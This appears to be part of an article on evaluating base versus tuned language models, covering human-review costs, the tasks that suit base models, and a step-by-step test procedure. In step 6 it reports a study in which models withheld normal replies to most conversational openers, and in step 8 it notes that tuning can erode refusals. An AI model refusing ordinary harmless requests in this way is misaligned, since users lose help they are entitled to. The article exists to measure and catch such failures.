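Two models with nearly the same accuracy can require very different amounts of human review. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 systems on 750 questions about patients' medical records. GPT-5.4 was right on 72.8% and Sonnet 5 on 72.5%. For GPT-5.4 to qualify at a target of 76%, a person had to check 39.2% of cases, compared with 29.6% for Sonnet 5, a difference of 96 reviews per 1,000 cases.

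Calculations like these often assume that the person is always right. If the person gets 5% of the passed-on questions wrong, each passed-on question costs h + 0.05L on average. When L = 20h, this doubles the cost of declining and lowers the break-even probability from 95% to 90%.

### When a base model is a realistic choice

A base model suits work in which developers control the whole prompt and software can check the form of the output. For example, developers can use completion prompts to extract facts into a database, and the software can discard anything that doesn't parse. Another example is completing a user's text in an editor, where the user wants the text continued. Base models' better calibrated probabilities may also make it easier to set a confidence threshold outside the model.

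Even in such work, the advantage depends on the task. The base gemma-3-27b was the best model that Khalil and Mourad submitted, but it scored only 0.316 on the seating capacity of venues. For sorting text into fixed categories, a small model trained on labelled examples may be better than either version. Gupta trained one on 33,486 labelled tickets, and it chose the right queue for 87.9% of 1,000 test tickets, compared with 47.7% for the best prompted language model.

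A base model is a poor choice for open chat because users write their own prompts, many of them bare questions, and a base model's answers and refusals depend heavily on the text around the request. A developer could add a conversation template, worked examples, a rule for when to stop and a safety filter, but supervised tuning usually achieves most of this more simply. If wrong answers are the concern in a chat application, a tuned model with a threshold applied outside it is a more natural starting point than a base model.

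### A test procedure

The following test takes a few days of work for a small team, most of it spent on collecting and grading questions.

1. Estimate L and h before looking at any results, as a range if necessary. For questions that have no answer, count a clear refusal as correct.
2. Collect several hundred real questions from the intended users, in their natural proportions, including questions with no answer. Use half to choose prompts and thresholds, and keep the other half for the final test.
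3. Run each version exactly as it would run in use, with the same system prompt, template, length limit and weights. Small differences matter. Moon trained the final Olmo 3 model to decline at stated thresholds, and at 0.75 it answered 1% of questions. After Moon added "Keep your reply to a few words", it answered over 93%. Compressing the released model's weights to 8 bits raised its cost by about 0.1h per question at L = 4h.
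4. Label every reply correct, wrong or unanswered, and record refusals and other non-answers separately. Read at least a hundred replies, including some from each label, to check the grader.
5. Calculate the cost of each version across the whole range of L and h, along with the cost of sending everything to a person. Resample the questions to see how often the cheapest option changes.
6. Test harmful requests and harmless ones that resemble them, and report the two refusal rates separately. If a model complies with none of 100 harmful requests, its true rate could still be about 3%. Include ordinary small talk among the harmless requests. In *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models* (2026), an adjustment to models' internal states that made them decline unanswerable questions also made them withhold a normal reply to 64% to 90% of conversational openers,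 up from 8% to 14%.
7. Fix the version, prompt and threshold, then run the final half of the questions once. If the result disappoints and the team changes something, it needs new questions for the next final test.
8. Repeat the test after any further tuning, even on harmless data. Such tuning can weaken safety refusals, and *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites evidence that it can erode knowledge refusals too. Refit any outside threshold at the same time.
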